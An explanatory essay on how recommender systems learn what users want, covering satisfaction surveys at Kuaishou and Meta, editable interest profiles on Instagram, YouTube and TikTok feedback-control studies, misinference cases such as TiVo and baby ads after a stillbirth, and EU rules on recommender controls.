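*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou surveys its viewers. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and viewers can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer it less than 2% of the time, so the company gets an answer for fewer than one view in ten thousand. At that rate, someone who watched a hundred videos a day would answer at most about once every hundred days. Nearly everything the model learns about one person's satisfaction must therefore come from other people's answers.

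Li and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour. People had engaged more than they usually did with videos they said they were satisfied with, and less with those they said they were dissatisfied with. This suggests that people do not answer at random. But a survey is most useful where answers and behaviour disagree, and an overall correlation can't show which is right in those cases.

The question also misses some disagreements because users see it only after watching for seven seconds or reaching the middle of the video. The father who swiped past a ten-minute recipe because he was tired would never get to say that he wanted it.

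If Kuaishou simply mixed the answers into its ordinary training data, the much larger number of clicks and views would swamp them. Li and colleagues therefore built a model with a shared lower part and two upper branches, one that learns from behaviour and one that learns from answers. The answer branch learns from pairs of videos. Suppose a viewer was satisfied with video A and dissatisfied with video B. The branch gives each video a score s, and

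predicted chance that A is the better video = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the branch to raise this figure for pairs like A and B.

Training on the answers also changes a small set of extra weights in the shared part, but not its other weights. The behaviour branch uses the extra weights but can't change them, so training on clicks can't overwrite what the model has learned from the answers. Finally, training pushes the behaviour branch to score A higher relative to B, with the answer branch as a reference point. This step adapts a method for training language models on human preferences. The live service uses only the behaviour branch to rank videos.

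Li and colleagues tested the model for seven days in two settings on the platform, using 5.1% of its main traffic.

| Measure | Change in first setting | Change in second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The changes are small but consistent. The answers are the most direct evidence that the new feed suited people better, although the same question was used for both training and testing. Watch time is weaker evidence, since it would also rise if the feed had become harder to put down. A week is too short to show whether people came to regret the extra viewing.

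### How well behaviour predicts stated interest

On Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, Meta asks people in a random sample of viewing sessions to rate from one to five how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of predicting these ratings, reduced to yes or no. The older one used rules to infer interest from behaviour, and the other is a model trained on survey answers. When the rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the model. The rules found 45.4% of the true matches and the model found 66.1%. Across all videos, the rules were correct 59.5% of the time and the model 71.5%.

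Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test were matches. For every 1,000 videos, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Method | Matches found | Matches missed | Other videos wrongly called matches | Other videos correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rules | 180 | 210 | 190 | 420 |
| Survey-trained model | 260 | 130 | 150 | 460 |

Someone who answered "no match" for every video would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules. That strategy would leave nothing to recommend, so the rules were still of some use. But a video chosen by the rules was only moderately more likely to be a match than one chosen at random (48% against 39%).

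The survey-trained model takes the main system's predictions of behaviour as inputs, so the comparison does not show that behaviour is uninformative. Some of the model's advantage probably comes from interpreting the same behaviour better, which is what Kleinberg and colleagues hoped a small survey would make possible. The model also has new inputs about users and videos, and the figures don't show how much of the advantage comes from those inputs and how much from better interpretation.

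In a live trial with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, so in this case the platform improved users' ratings of their feeds without losing engagement.

### Who answers

People who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that some TikTok users were much more likely than others to answer questions in the feed. They trained a second model to predict how likely each user was to answer, then weighted answers by the inverse of that probability, as Schnabel and colleagues did with ratings.

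The weights helped most with the quarter of users least likely to answer the satisfaction survey. For these users, the unweighted model distinguished a disliked video from another video 71% of the time, and the weighted model did so 85.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues could check the predictions only against answers they had received, so the test did not include people who never answer.

Weights also fail if the same person answers more readily in some moods than in others. Suppose viewers are pleased with half of their videos and annoyed by the other half, but answer 3% of the questions when annoyed and 1% when pleased. Three-quarters of the answers will then be negative. If everyone behaves this way, weighting people by their usual willingness to answer will not correct the skew. Yu and colleagues also leave open how to handle people who tap an answer at random.

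Even people who have volunteered for research may not answer surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, an academic project that has emailed personalised selections of Associated Press stories to subscribers since January 2025. All the subscribers have agreed to take part in studies. Each week they receive a survey, which rotates through topics such as how they experience the newsletter and whether it meets their needs. The researchers kept it brief by using a single question per topic, but still report "very low engagement with weekly surveys".

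The missing answers matter more here than on a video app, because many subscribers read the headlines without clicking on any story. Someone who learned all they wanted from the headlines leaves the same click record as someone who found nothing worth reading, and a survey is the obvious way to distinguish them. Higley and colleagues are considering paying people to respond, which should produce more answers, though some people might then rush through the questions.

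### What a question about one video can capture

The wording of a question affects what a platform learns. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three survey questions in a Meta video feed. The surveys ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, and each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. Unlike Kuaishou's question, these could appear after skipped videos. The paper tested how much the answer to each question improved a prediction of whether the person would return to watch videos the next day.

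| Answer added to the prediction | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues then used predicted answers to that question to rank videos in a 14-day trial. People tapped "not interested" less often, reported less content and used the app in very slightly more sessions.

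This is clearly the best of the three questions for a company that wants people to come back, but it may not be the best guide to what people want. The father could truthfully say that he was very likely to return for more eating contests and that the last one was barely worth his time. If a platform chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits, it will choose the question that gets the first answer, and it may repeat the error that the survey was meant to correct.

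People's answers to the three questions overlap only partly. Across types of content, wanting to return had a correlation of 0.63 with finding videos worthwhile and 0.58 with interest. Wanting to return was more closely related to whether a video was worth the time for subjects such as learning and DIY, and to interest for subjects such as celebrities and fashion. A platform that asks only one of these questions could therefore misjudge some kinds of video more than others.

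None of the three questions covers a whole evening. The father might be satisfied with each of ten eating-contest videos and still wish he had stopped after the second. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their question measures only the value of a single recommendation, and they suggest surveys about whole sessions as a next step. Such a survey could detect his regret, but it would not show which video he should have stopped after.

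### Using one clear signal to interpret the others

A platform can also look for evidence of value in what users already do. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat the value of a recommendation as something nobody can observe directly, much as psychologists treat personality. They pick one action with a fairly clear meaning, called an anchor, and use it to estimate what other actions indicate about value. They applied the method to Twitter notifications, using data from millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that users never tap it on a notification they value.

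The method makes three further assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else people have done, they tap the button at different rates for notifications they value and notifications they don't.
- Tapping the button does not cause any of the other actions in the model.
- Once someone has tapped the button, whether they clicked on the notification first gives no further information about its value.

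Milli and colleagues also had to choose a starting estimate of what share of notifications people value, and set it at half. To learn how people treat notifications they don't value, they looked at some that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that recipients valued none of them.

As an invented example, suppose Twitter's algorithm sends 1,000 notifications, of which people value 500.

| What people do | What the method infers |
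|---|---|
| They click on 24% of random notifications | They also click on 24% of the 500 unwanted ones, which is 120 |
| They click on 300 of the 1,000 notifications | The other 180 clicks are on valued ones, so a clicked notification has a 60% chance of being valued |
| They tap "See less often" on 24 of those 300 | They tap the button on one in five of the 120 clicked but unwanted notifications |
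| They reply to 50 of those 300, and tap the button on one of the 50 | That one tap represents five unwanted notifications, so a notification with a reply has a 90% chance of being valued |

The estimates depend heavily on how the model connects the actions. Twitter users were more likely to tap the button after clicking, probably because they needed to read a post before judging it. Suppose people in the example tap the button 50 times in all. A model that left out the connection with clicking would set the tapping rate at one in ten unwanted notifications, clicked or not. The 24 taps after a click would then represent 240 unwanted notifications, and the estimated chance that a clicked notification is valued would fall from 60% to 20%.

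Milli and colleagues made this mistake in an early version of their model. For each action, the table shows three versions' estimates of how likely it is that the user valued the notification.

| Action | All actions treated as unrelated, given value | Most connections included | Link from clicking and opening to the button added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0% | 32% | 65% |
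| Watching a video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Following a link | 0% | 32% | 84% |
| Replying | 36% | 57% | 93% |

The zeros in the first version replace negative probabilities, which are impossible and so show that its assumptions were wrong. The second version produced valid probabilities, but most of them implied that people valued notifications less if they had engaged with them. Milli and colleagues preferred the third because it fitted their expectations, for example that a reply is better evidence of value than a click. This makes the model plausible, but it doesn't show that 93% of the notifications people replied to were valuable to them, since some replies are angry. The researchers suggest comparing such estimates with what users say they value, the kind of evidence the Twitter audit later collected.

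They also acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with random notifications. If an algorithm has learned to attract clicks, people will click more on the notifications it chooses even if they do not value those notifications more. In the example, the method would still count all 180 extra clicks as signs of value.

The feedback chosen as the anchor can also be misread. Milli and colleagues warn against assuming that people value whatever they mark as a favourite, because some people use that button to save a post for later or to end a conversation. "See less often" is clearer, but it does not show what the person objects to, which could be the subject, the author or the number of notifications.

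### Television recorders that misjudged their owners

Owners of TiVo, an early digital video recorder, ran into this problem more than twenty years ago. TiVo recorded extra programmes based on details such as the actors and genres of programmes its owner had already chosen, and owners could correct it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *What to do when your TiVo thinks you're a pregnant gay man*, a forum post by a user called vniow, reproduces a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article about people whom TiVo, Amazon and similar services had misjudged. TiVo also promoted some programmes for money, but the company said that it kept these out of the suggestions, which would mean that the strange recordings came from wrong guesses about owners' tastes.

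| Person and action | What the system then offered | Inference that failed | Evidence the system lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Binder recorded a film about a man whose wife becomes bisexual | A stream of programmes with gay themes | He liked the film's subject | He had made the film himself |
| Ray Everett-Church bought a baby book | Weeks of parenting books | He was expecting a child | The book was for a pregnant friend |
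| A. J. Meyer ordered a documentary about New York | Many documentaries, including one on the history of the thimble | He liked documentaries in general | What had attracted him to this one |
| David Cohen gave a thumbs-down to everything Korean | The Chinese news | He objected only to Korean programmes | Why he had rejected them |

Cohen's thumbs-down was an unambiguous rejection, and the recorder stopped offering Korean programmes. But it had no way to detect that his reason for rejecting them might also apply to the Chinese news.

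Other owners caused new errors while trying to correct old ones. Basil Iwanyk, a film executive who is straight, kept finding programmes with gay themes on his recorder, so he recorded war films to change its suggestions. It then offered him documentaries about leading Nazis, because it had no data on why he had chosen the war films. People who try to steer a music service's recommendations, as many of Cen and colleagues' participants did, can get wrong suggestions for the same reason.

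Time's *A TiVo Into Your Soul* describes a recorder with too little data. A columnist asked a new TiVo to record a political interview programme, a war film and a British sitcom. By the next morning it had added an American sitcom, a teen comedy and two Spanish-language programmes, although the columnist spoke no Spanish. Three requests were too few to show much about the columnist's taste, and the recorder evidently had no information about which languages the columnist understood. The columnist spent a Sunday afternoon correcting it with the thumbs buttons.

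The *Journal* article also includes a case in which TiVo was right. Dino Leon and his partner, who are gay, recorded programmes such as Jerry Springer's talk show to confuse TiVo, but it kept recording gay programmes. Showing that a recommender's inference is wrong therefore requires evidence of what the owner likes, beyond the owner's complaints or attempts to mislead it.

### Baby advertisements after a stillbirth

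Some wrong inferences cause much more distress. Gillian Brockell, a video editor at *The Washington Post*, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. The following month she published an open letter to technology companies, reproduced in The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth* (2018). She accepted that they had good evidence of her pregnancy, since she had used hashtags about it on Instagram, clicked on ads for maternity clothes and thanked friends online for coming to her baby shower.

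A woman whose baby was stillborn still saw advertisements for maternity and baby products when she returned to social media. BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies* reports that she tried to stop them by marking them as not relevant. According to CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies*, she then saw advertisements for nursing bras and pushchairs, along with tips for getting a baby to sleep through the night. She concluded that the software had taken her rejection of the earlier advertisements as a sign that she had given birth to a living child.

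Her explanation is plausible, since a new mother has no more use for maternity clothes. But advertisers might also show pushchairs to anyone they believe to be eight months pregnant, so the change may have had nothing to do with her taps. Either way, the systems had inferred from her pregnancy that she would want things for a baby, and they had no information that the baby had died. That could not have been inferred from her taps, because people also hide such advertisements when they have already bought what they need or dislike the product.

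Brockell asked why the companies had not noticed that she had also searched Google for "baby not moving". A company that selects advertisements on another site may not be able to see a Google search. The search is also weak evidence of a stillbirth, because many people make similar searches during pregnancies that end well. A system could combine more signals like this one to detect a loss, but it would have to monitor people's medical worries more closely, and it would still sometimes be wrong.

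Detecting the loss might not have been enough either. The day after the letter appeared, Brockell posted that something about adoption had come up in her feed, although she had not been searching for it and was still grieving. This may have been a coincidence, but if it was a response to her loss, the software had detected the loss correctly and still shown her something she did not want.

Facebook's head of advertising, Rob Goldman, apologised to Brockell and pointed out that users could block advertisements on some painful topics. He admitted that the setting needed improvement. The Mighty explained that it covered only alcohol, pets and parenting. Such a setting has an advantage over better inference because it lets people say what they do not want to see without explaining why. But it helps only those grieving people who know it exists, and it does not correct what other companies have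 inferred. Brockell told BuzzFeed News that she was also getting emails about tracking her dead child's credit.

### From a single case to a rate

A report like Brockell's can show that a kind of error exists and suggest what caused it, but not how common it is. CBS News cites an official figure of about 24,000 stillbirths in the United States in 2013. This figure indicates how many families could face the problem each year, but not how many see such advertisements or fail to stop them. Journalists also look for striking cases, and most users have no reason to write about a feed that suits them. Other errors never produce a complaint because users don't know about the programmes the system failed to recommend.

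Interviews with people after a pregnancy loss, an illness or a bereavement could reveal what they searched for, what they tried to hide and what they would have welcomed. A platform could then estimate how often an error occurs by asking a random sample of the people who hide baby advertisements whether the topic had become painful. Some would find the question itself painful, so it would need to be easy to dismiss, and, as with the interviews, only people willing to answer would be represented.

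## Trials that show users their inferred profile and let them correct it

Brockell could hide advertisements one at a time, but she could not see what the companies had inferred about her or tell them that it was no longer true. Meta now lets people see and correct their inferred profiles on Instagram and Facebook, and in October 2026 it published trials of what happens after people edit them. Earlier research had tested a weaker kind of control, the buttons people use to reject individual videos.

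### YouTube's buttons in 2022

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* tested these buttons on YouTube in 2022 with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave them a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video, and randomly assigned them to groups. In four groups the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals, and in a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes the experiment.

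Research assistants then compared the rejected videos with videos that YouTube recommended later. They labelled about 40,000 pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

| What the button sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removal from the watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
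| "Not interested" | 11% |

The control group matters because bad recommendations became rarer over the weeks even without the buttons. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that decline would have looked like an effect of the buttons.

Using a model trained on the assistants' labels, Mozilla estimated that only 2.3% of later recommendations in the control group resembled a rejected video. If the percentages in the table held for all recommendations, "not interested" would reduce the number of such recommendations per thousand from 23 to about 20, and "don't recommend channel" would reduce it to about 13. The true figures could differ, because the assistants mostly judged pairs of videos that an early version of the model had selected as likely to be similar.

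Even a few bad recommendations can be tiresome. One participant removed from their history a video about a grandmother whose diet of cookie dough had damaged her bones. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending medical horror stories in the same format.

YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, a spokeswoman said, "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is fair for some of the pairs, because a person who rejects one horror compilation may be happy to see another. But the policy also means that people who wanted to reject a whole topic had no button for it.

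Tubefilter (2022) raised two further doubts: the volunteers had chosen to install the extension, and Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Self-selection limits how far the results apply to other users, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between randomly assigned groups. The commercial rivalry is a good reason to look for an independent test.

### A different answer from automated accounts

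In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested ways to remove a topic from YouTube's recommendations, using data from August 2022. Automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as left-wing politics or criticism of religion, then repeatedly used a single method to remove it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. No method significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

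Differences between the two studies help explain the figures of 11% and 88% for the same button. The automated accounts pressed it whenever the topic appeared on the homepage, and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose to and went on using YouTube, and some probably watched more videos like the ones they had rejected. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside playing videos, where both studies found the buttons less effective. The button therefore seems to do little unless someone uses it with unusual persistence.

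Even a "not interested" button that works conveys very little. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, 21 participants reported using the button, and one said that pressing it on many similar posts might bring up more niche content. That person wanted variety and may have had nothing against the subject, so a system that recorded a dislike of it would have misread explicit feedback.

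### How Meta's system writes a profile

Instagram uses language models to turn its numerical profiles into readable words. The models examine clusters of similar posts and describe them with phrases such as "men's fashion". *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Meta has built on this idea. Instagram users see its output in a feature called Your Algorithm.

In CLEAR, a language model first reads a condensed record of the person's recent activity, selected to cover a range of topics rather than only the latest ones, and proposes interests. The system then searches the person's history for events that support each proposal, partly by content and partly by which items the same people engage with. It drops proposals with fewer than three supporting events. If two phrases such as "watercolours" and "painting tutorials" rest on the same events, it can treat them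 as duplicates. GISTBench applies a similar test to profiles that are already finished.

The system then displays some of the remaining interests, and the person can edit them, for example by removing "reality TV" and adding "painting". It stores these edits separately from the model's inferences, and they take precedence until the person changes them. If the person watches a reality show the following week, the model may well infer "reality TV" again, but the stored removal keeps it out of the profile. An added interest needs no supporting events, since a new interest may not have any. Inferred interests can expire as their evidence ages, but the person's additions do not.

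The list is only one part of the recommender, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that it shows everything the system has learned. The ranking models continue to learn from ordinary viewing. Removing "reality TV" therefore corrects the written profile, but the reality shows the person has watched can still influence their recommendations.

### Which interests people rejected

Meta asked 393 users to check their displayed interests, and they gave 7,261 ratings, about 18 each. They judged about 88.5% of the interests accurate. The last column of the table below shows how often they gave each reason for rejecting an interest, as a share of all the displayed interests.

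| Reason for rejecting an interest | Share of rejected interests | Approximate share of all displayed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Had viewed such content without personal interest | 41% | 4.7% |
| The interest was a passing one | 29% | 3.3% |
| No personal interest | 21% | 2.4% |
| Other | 9% | 1.0% |

The first two reasons account for 70% of the rejections, and in those cases the system had usually read the record correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Asking people to check the list catches these errors. Requiring more supporting events would not reliably prevent them, since someone who spent two weeks reading about a friend's illness would generate plenty of such events.

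The 88.5% figure is probably slightly too high, because people who see a plausible list may approve of entries they would not have thought of themselves. Accuracy is also a modest standard, since the father would have to admit that "eating contests" describes his viewing even if he wishes he weren't drawn to them. Being able to remove an accurate entry may matter as much to him as being able to correct a false one.

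### Interests that never reach the list

Users can judge only the interests they see, so the 88.5% measures precision but not recall, the share of a person's interests that the profile includes. A company could raise the figure by showing only the interests it was most confident about.

Guo and colleagues report separate tests that do count missed interests. In one, users confirmed the interests that a system had proposed and added any it had left out. Of the first ten interests proposed by Meta's small specialised model, 81% were right, but they covered only 29% of the users' interests. Much of this shortfall comes from the limit of ten, since the two figures imply that users had roughly 28 interests each and even ten correct entries would have covered only about 36%. On whole profiles, Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on accuracy and coverage combined, 0.71 against 0.55,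 but in an earlier comparison it had cost about 216 times as much to run.

The rule about supporting events also hides interests. In another test, Guo and colleagues varied the rule and compared the resulting profiles with reference profiles written by a language model.

| Supporting events required | Share of kept interests found in the reference | Share of reference interests kept |
|---|---|---|
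| None | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% |

Meta required three supporting events because it prioritized the accuracy of what it displays. Compared with no requirement, this raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points but lost more than a third of the interests the system would otherwise have found. The lost interests are presumably mainly those that are new or that people seldom act on. The father has never seen a video of a ten-minute dinner, so "quick family meals" would have no supporting events and would not appear in his profile unless he thought to add it himself.

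### What happens after someone adds an interest

On the day that Instagram users added interests, they received at least one matching video for an average of 79.6% of them. But the recommender would have shown some of those videos anyway. To find out how many, Guo and colleagues ran a randomised trial that switched off parts of the system one after another. One part gives matching videos extra points in the ranking, another reserves places for them near the top of the feed, and a third searches for videos on the new interest.

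| Part switched off, in this order | Fall in the share of new interests with a matching video that day |
|---|---|
| Extra ranking points | 8.7 points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 points |
| Search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All three | 33.5 points |

Subtracting 33.5 points from 79.6% suggests that about 46% of new interests would have received a matching video without any of these parts. This figure is rough because the trial counted matches a little more narrowly. The order in which the researchers switched the parts off affects each part's contribution but not the total. The randomised groups therefore provide good evidence that an edit changes what people see.

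One matching video is a low standard, but a system could also show too many. A person who adds "painting" may not want it to fill the feed. CLEAR keeps a running count of how much someone has recently seen on each interest and holds back further videos on that interest when the count is high. In a six-day trial, updating this count in real time instead of once a day led to a 15.4% drop in Meta's measure of days on which an interest flooded the feed.

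The trial measured whether people received matching videos, not whether they were glad to see them. If the father added "quick family meals", he would probably see a recipe that day, but the trial did not measure whether he had asked for the right thing.

### What happens after someone removes an interest

Guo and colleagues tested the removal of interests in another randomised trial. Meta's existing filter blocks videos in the same cluster as the removed interest. Some users also got a new feature that lowers the rank of ordinary recommendations similar to that interest. If a user removed reality shows, for example, the feature might lower the rank of a gossip clip about one that the system had filed under celebrities. The table compares users who had both the filter and the new feature with those who had only the filter.

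| Time since removal | Reduction in removed interests that reappeared |
|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% |
| 7 days | 21.8% |
| 14 days | 15.3% |
| 28 days | 24.0% |

The new feature still helped after four weeks, which is much longer than most live trials of recommenders last. But these reductions are relative, so they don't show how often removed interests still reappeared, which anyone who has removed a painful topic would want to know. On the first day, the feature could have lowered the share of removed interests that reappeared from 50% to 44%, or from 5% to 4.4%.

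The trial also does not show what removing an interest achieves by itself, because everybody in it had the filter. Mozilla could measure the effect of YouTube's buttons because its control group's rejections were not sent to YouTube. Meta had similar groups in its trial of added interests, where it switched off the filtering of removed interests for some users. But Guo and colleagues report only that this made no measurable difference to the delivery of added interests, as one would expect.

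### More likes and less viewing time

Guo and colleagues also compared how viewers of Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, responded to videos that matched one of their declared interests with how they responded to other recommended videos. All the viewers had declared at least one interest.

| Response | Videos matching a declared interest | Other recommended videos |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55% | 9.90% |
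| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 points higher | |
| Viewing time per video | 10% lower | |

For every thousand videos, the matching ones drew about 16 more likes and 16 more quick skips. The comparison is descriptive because nobody assigned videos to the two groups at random. The videos in each group may differ in length, subject, quality and position in the feed, any of which could affect likes or viewing time. The result also depends on the comparison group. People watched the matching videos for 26% longer than videos they had opened through Instagram's search, and liked them almost twice as often.

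If the declarations did cause the differences, the extra likes could mean that people had asked for what they really wanted, and that viewing time is the misleading measure. This is possible, since *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that people in a dataset of short-video viewing explicitly flagged some videos as unwanted after watching them for a long time. In that case, Meta should show more videos that match the declarations, even if people spend somewhat less time watching.

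The lower viewing time could instead mean that people had asked for what they thought they ought to want. Liking a recipe video takes much less time than watching it. If so, the system should be cautious about declared interests, or at least check later whether people still want that content.

People may also have liked videos partly to tell the software what they wanted, as some of the music listeners did in Cen and colleagues' study. Someone who has just asked for painting videos has a reason to like the first few, even if only to confirm the request. The higher rate of likes would then reflect the request more than their opinion of the videos. Matching videos might also vary more in how well they suit the person, because the system has little data on what the person likes within a new interest.

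Meta could narrow these possibilities by asking people in its existing groups how satisfied they were with their feeds a month later, and comparing those whose additions took full effect with those for whom it had switched off the special treatment.

### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Some people who remove a topic from their profile will later watch a video about it. Trattner, writing in November 2026, asks whether the system should then follow the removal or the viewing. He distinguishes training a profile through behaviour from correcting it deliberately, and argues that a request to stop recommending a topic should have a defined effect. If the system treats the request as one more signal, the person can't tell when later signals will outweigh it.

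Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used automated accounts to test what TikTok does in this situation. Each account watched every video on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) until that topic made up about 40% of its feed. The researchers then copied the account's viewing history to new accounts to try different behaviour from the same starting point. For 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, and others watched the videos on the topic and marked each one "not interested". Over the next 200, some copies went back to watching the topic while matching copies continued to reject it.

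| Topic | Runs in which the topic returned after skipping | Runs in which it returned after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A topic "returned" if the account that had resumed watching saw significantly more of it than its twin. Topics returned less often after explicit rejection than after skipping, but renewed viewing still overrode the rejection in a third of the runs. Explicit rejection may look more durable than it is, because an account that sees almost no videos on a topic has few chances to resume watching them.

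Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. The word fits a user who is trying to avoid betting videos, but not one who tired of cooking videos, became interested again and would welcome their return. An automated account has no preferences, so the experiment can show that viewing outweighed the instruction but not whether it should have.

One argument for following the instruction is that later viewing is weakest as evidence in the cases that matter most. Suppose that one person in ten who removes a topic later wants it back, and that these people watch 80% of the videos on it that they come across, while the others watch 20%. Watching one such video then raises the chance that a person wants the topic back to about 31%, up from 10%, so they probably still want it kept out. Many people also remove a topic because they find it hard to resist. They might watch 80% of the videos whether or not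 they have changed their minds, in which case their viewing is no evidence either way. If someone keeps watching, it would be better to ask them what they want than to override the instruction.

The main current controls deal with the conflict in different ways. Meta's *User Control* describes "not interested" as feedback that its recommendation systems take into account. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook users can now add or remove interests by prompting a chatbot. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can post a public request that begins "Dear Algo", and PPC Land reports that the effect lasts three days. According to Trattner, TikTok states that its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

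| Control | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" on Meta's apps | Posts like the one rejected | Not specified, since it is one signal among others |
| Your Algorithm on Instagram | The written list of interests | Until the user changes it |
| "Dear Algo" on Threads | The user's feed, as requested | Three days |
| Topic controls on TikTok | How much of a subject appears | The subject never disappears completely |

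CLEAR comes closest to what Trattner asks for, because later inference cannot undo a stored edit. But an edit that lasts in the profile may not have a lasting effect on the feed. Facebook still weighs people's instructions alongside other signals, and removed interests still reappeared in Guo and colleagues' own trial.

Trattner would let a request to "show less" of something adapt to later behaviour, provided that people understand this when they make the request. He thinks a pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the person changes it, even if they read a related article in the meantime. He also wants platforms to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile, and to explain what they will show instead. Researchers could test whether platforms keep an excluded topic out until the agreed date.

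### What European law requires

According to Trattner, the European Union's Digital Services Act covers only part of this. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering a feed must let users choose between them directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

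A feed without profiling doesn't use a person's viewing, so it can't misread it, but it also loses everything the system had inferred correctly. Choosing between keeping the whole profile and switching it off is little help to someone who wants to correct one entry. Explaining the main parameters is useful, but it doesn't necessarily tell people what the system has inferred about them. Neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

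The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with "swift, direct and lasting effects". The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms meet their duties towards minors. Trattner would extend the principle of lasting effects to adults, possibly through the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission is still preparing.

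### Few people use controls, and wants change

Letting people correct their profiles may matter little if most never do. In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44% did not know the "not interested" button existed. On TikTok, the equivalent button is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video. Past experience may also discourage people from trying. DataEthics reports that 39.3% of people in Mozilla's survey felt YouTube's controls had made no difference to their recommendations.

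Some of this low use is a result of design. Mozilla's volunteers who had the "Stop Recommending" button on every video gave about 80 pieces of feedback per thousand videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own buttons. A few very active people made that difference too uncertain to rely on, but without them the figures were 50 and 23, a statistically significant difference. So an easier button roughly doubled feedback, although only among people who cared enough about their recommendations to join a study. Trattner accepts that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

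Corrections from a minority could still help everyone else. If people keep rejecting interests inferred from certain kinds of viewing, such as disaster news, a platform could lower its confidence in similar inferences about people who have never seen their profiles. Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal to learn from a small survey takes the same approach. In both cases, the people who give feedback may differ from those who don't.

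The other objection is that a permanent instruction can become outdated. Someone who adds "wedding planning" in the spring and marries in the summer no longer needs it. An inferred interest would eventually expire, but one the person added stays until they delete it. CLEAR reduces this problem by searching for more videos on an older interest only if the interest passes a threshold of recent views.

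Additions and removals probably need different rules, because a removal that lapses too early can do more harm than an addition or removal that lasts too long. If an addition lasts too long, the person has to skip some wedding videos. If a removal lasts too long, they miss videos they might now enjoy, though they can still search for them. But if a removal lapses too early, a woman whose baby was stillborn may see pushchairs in her feed again. An addition could reasonably expire after a few months unless the person renews it, while a removal should last until the person lifts it.
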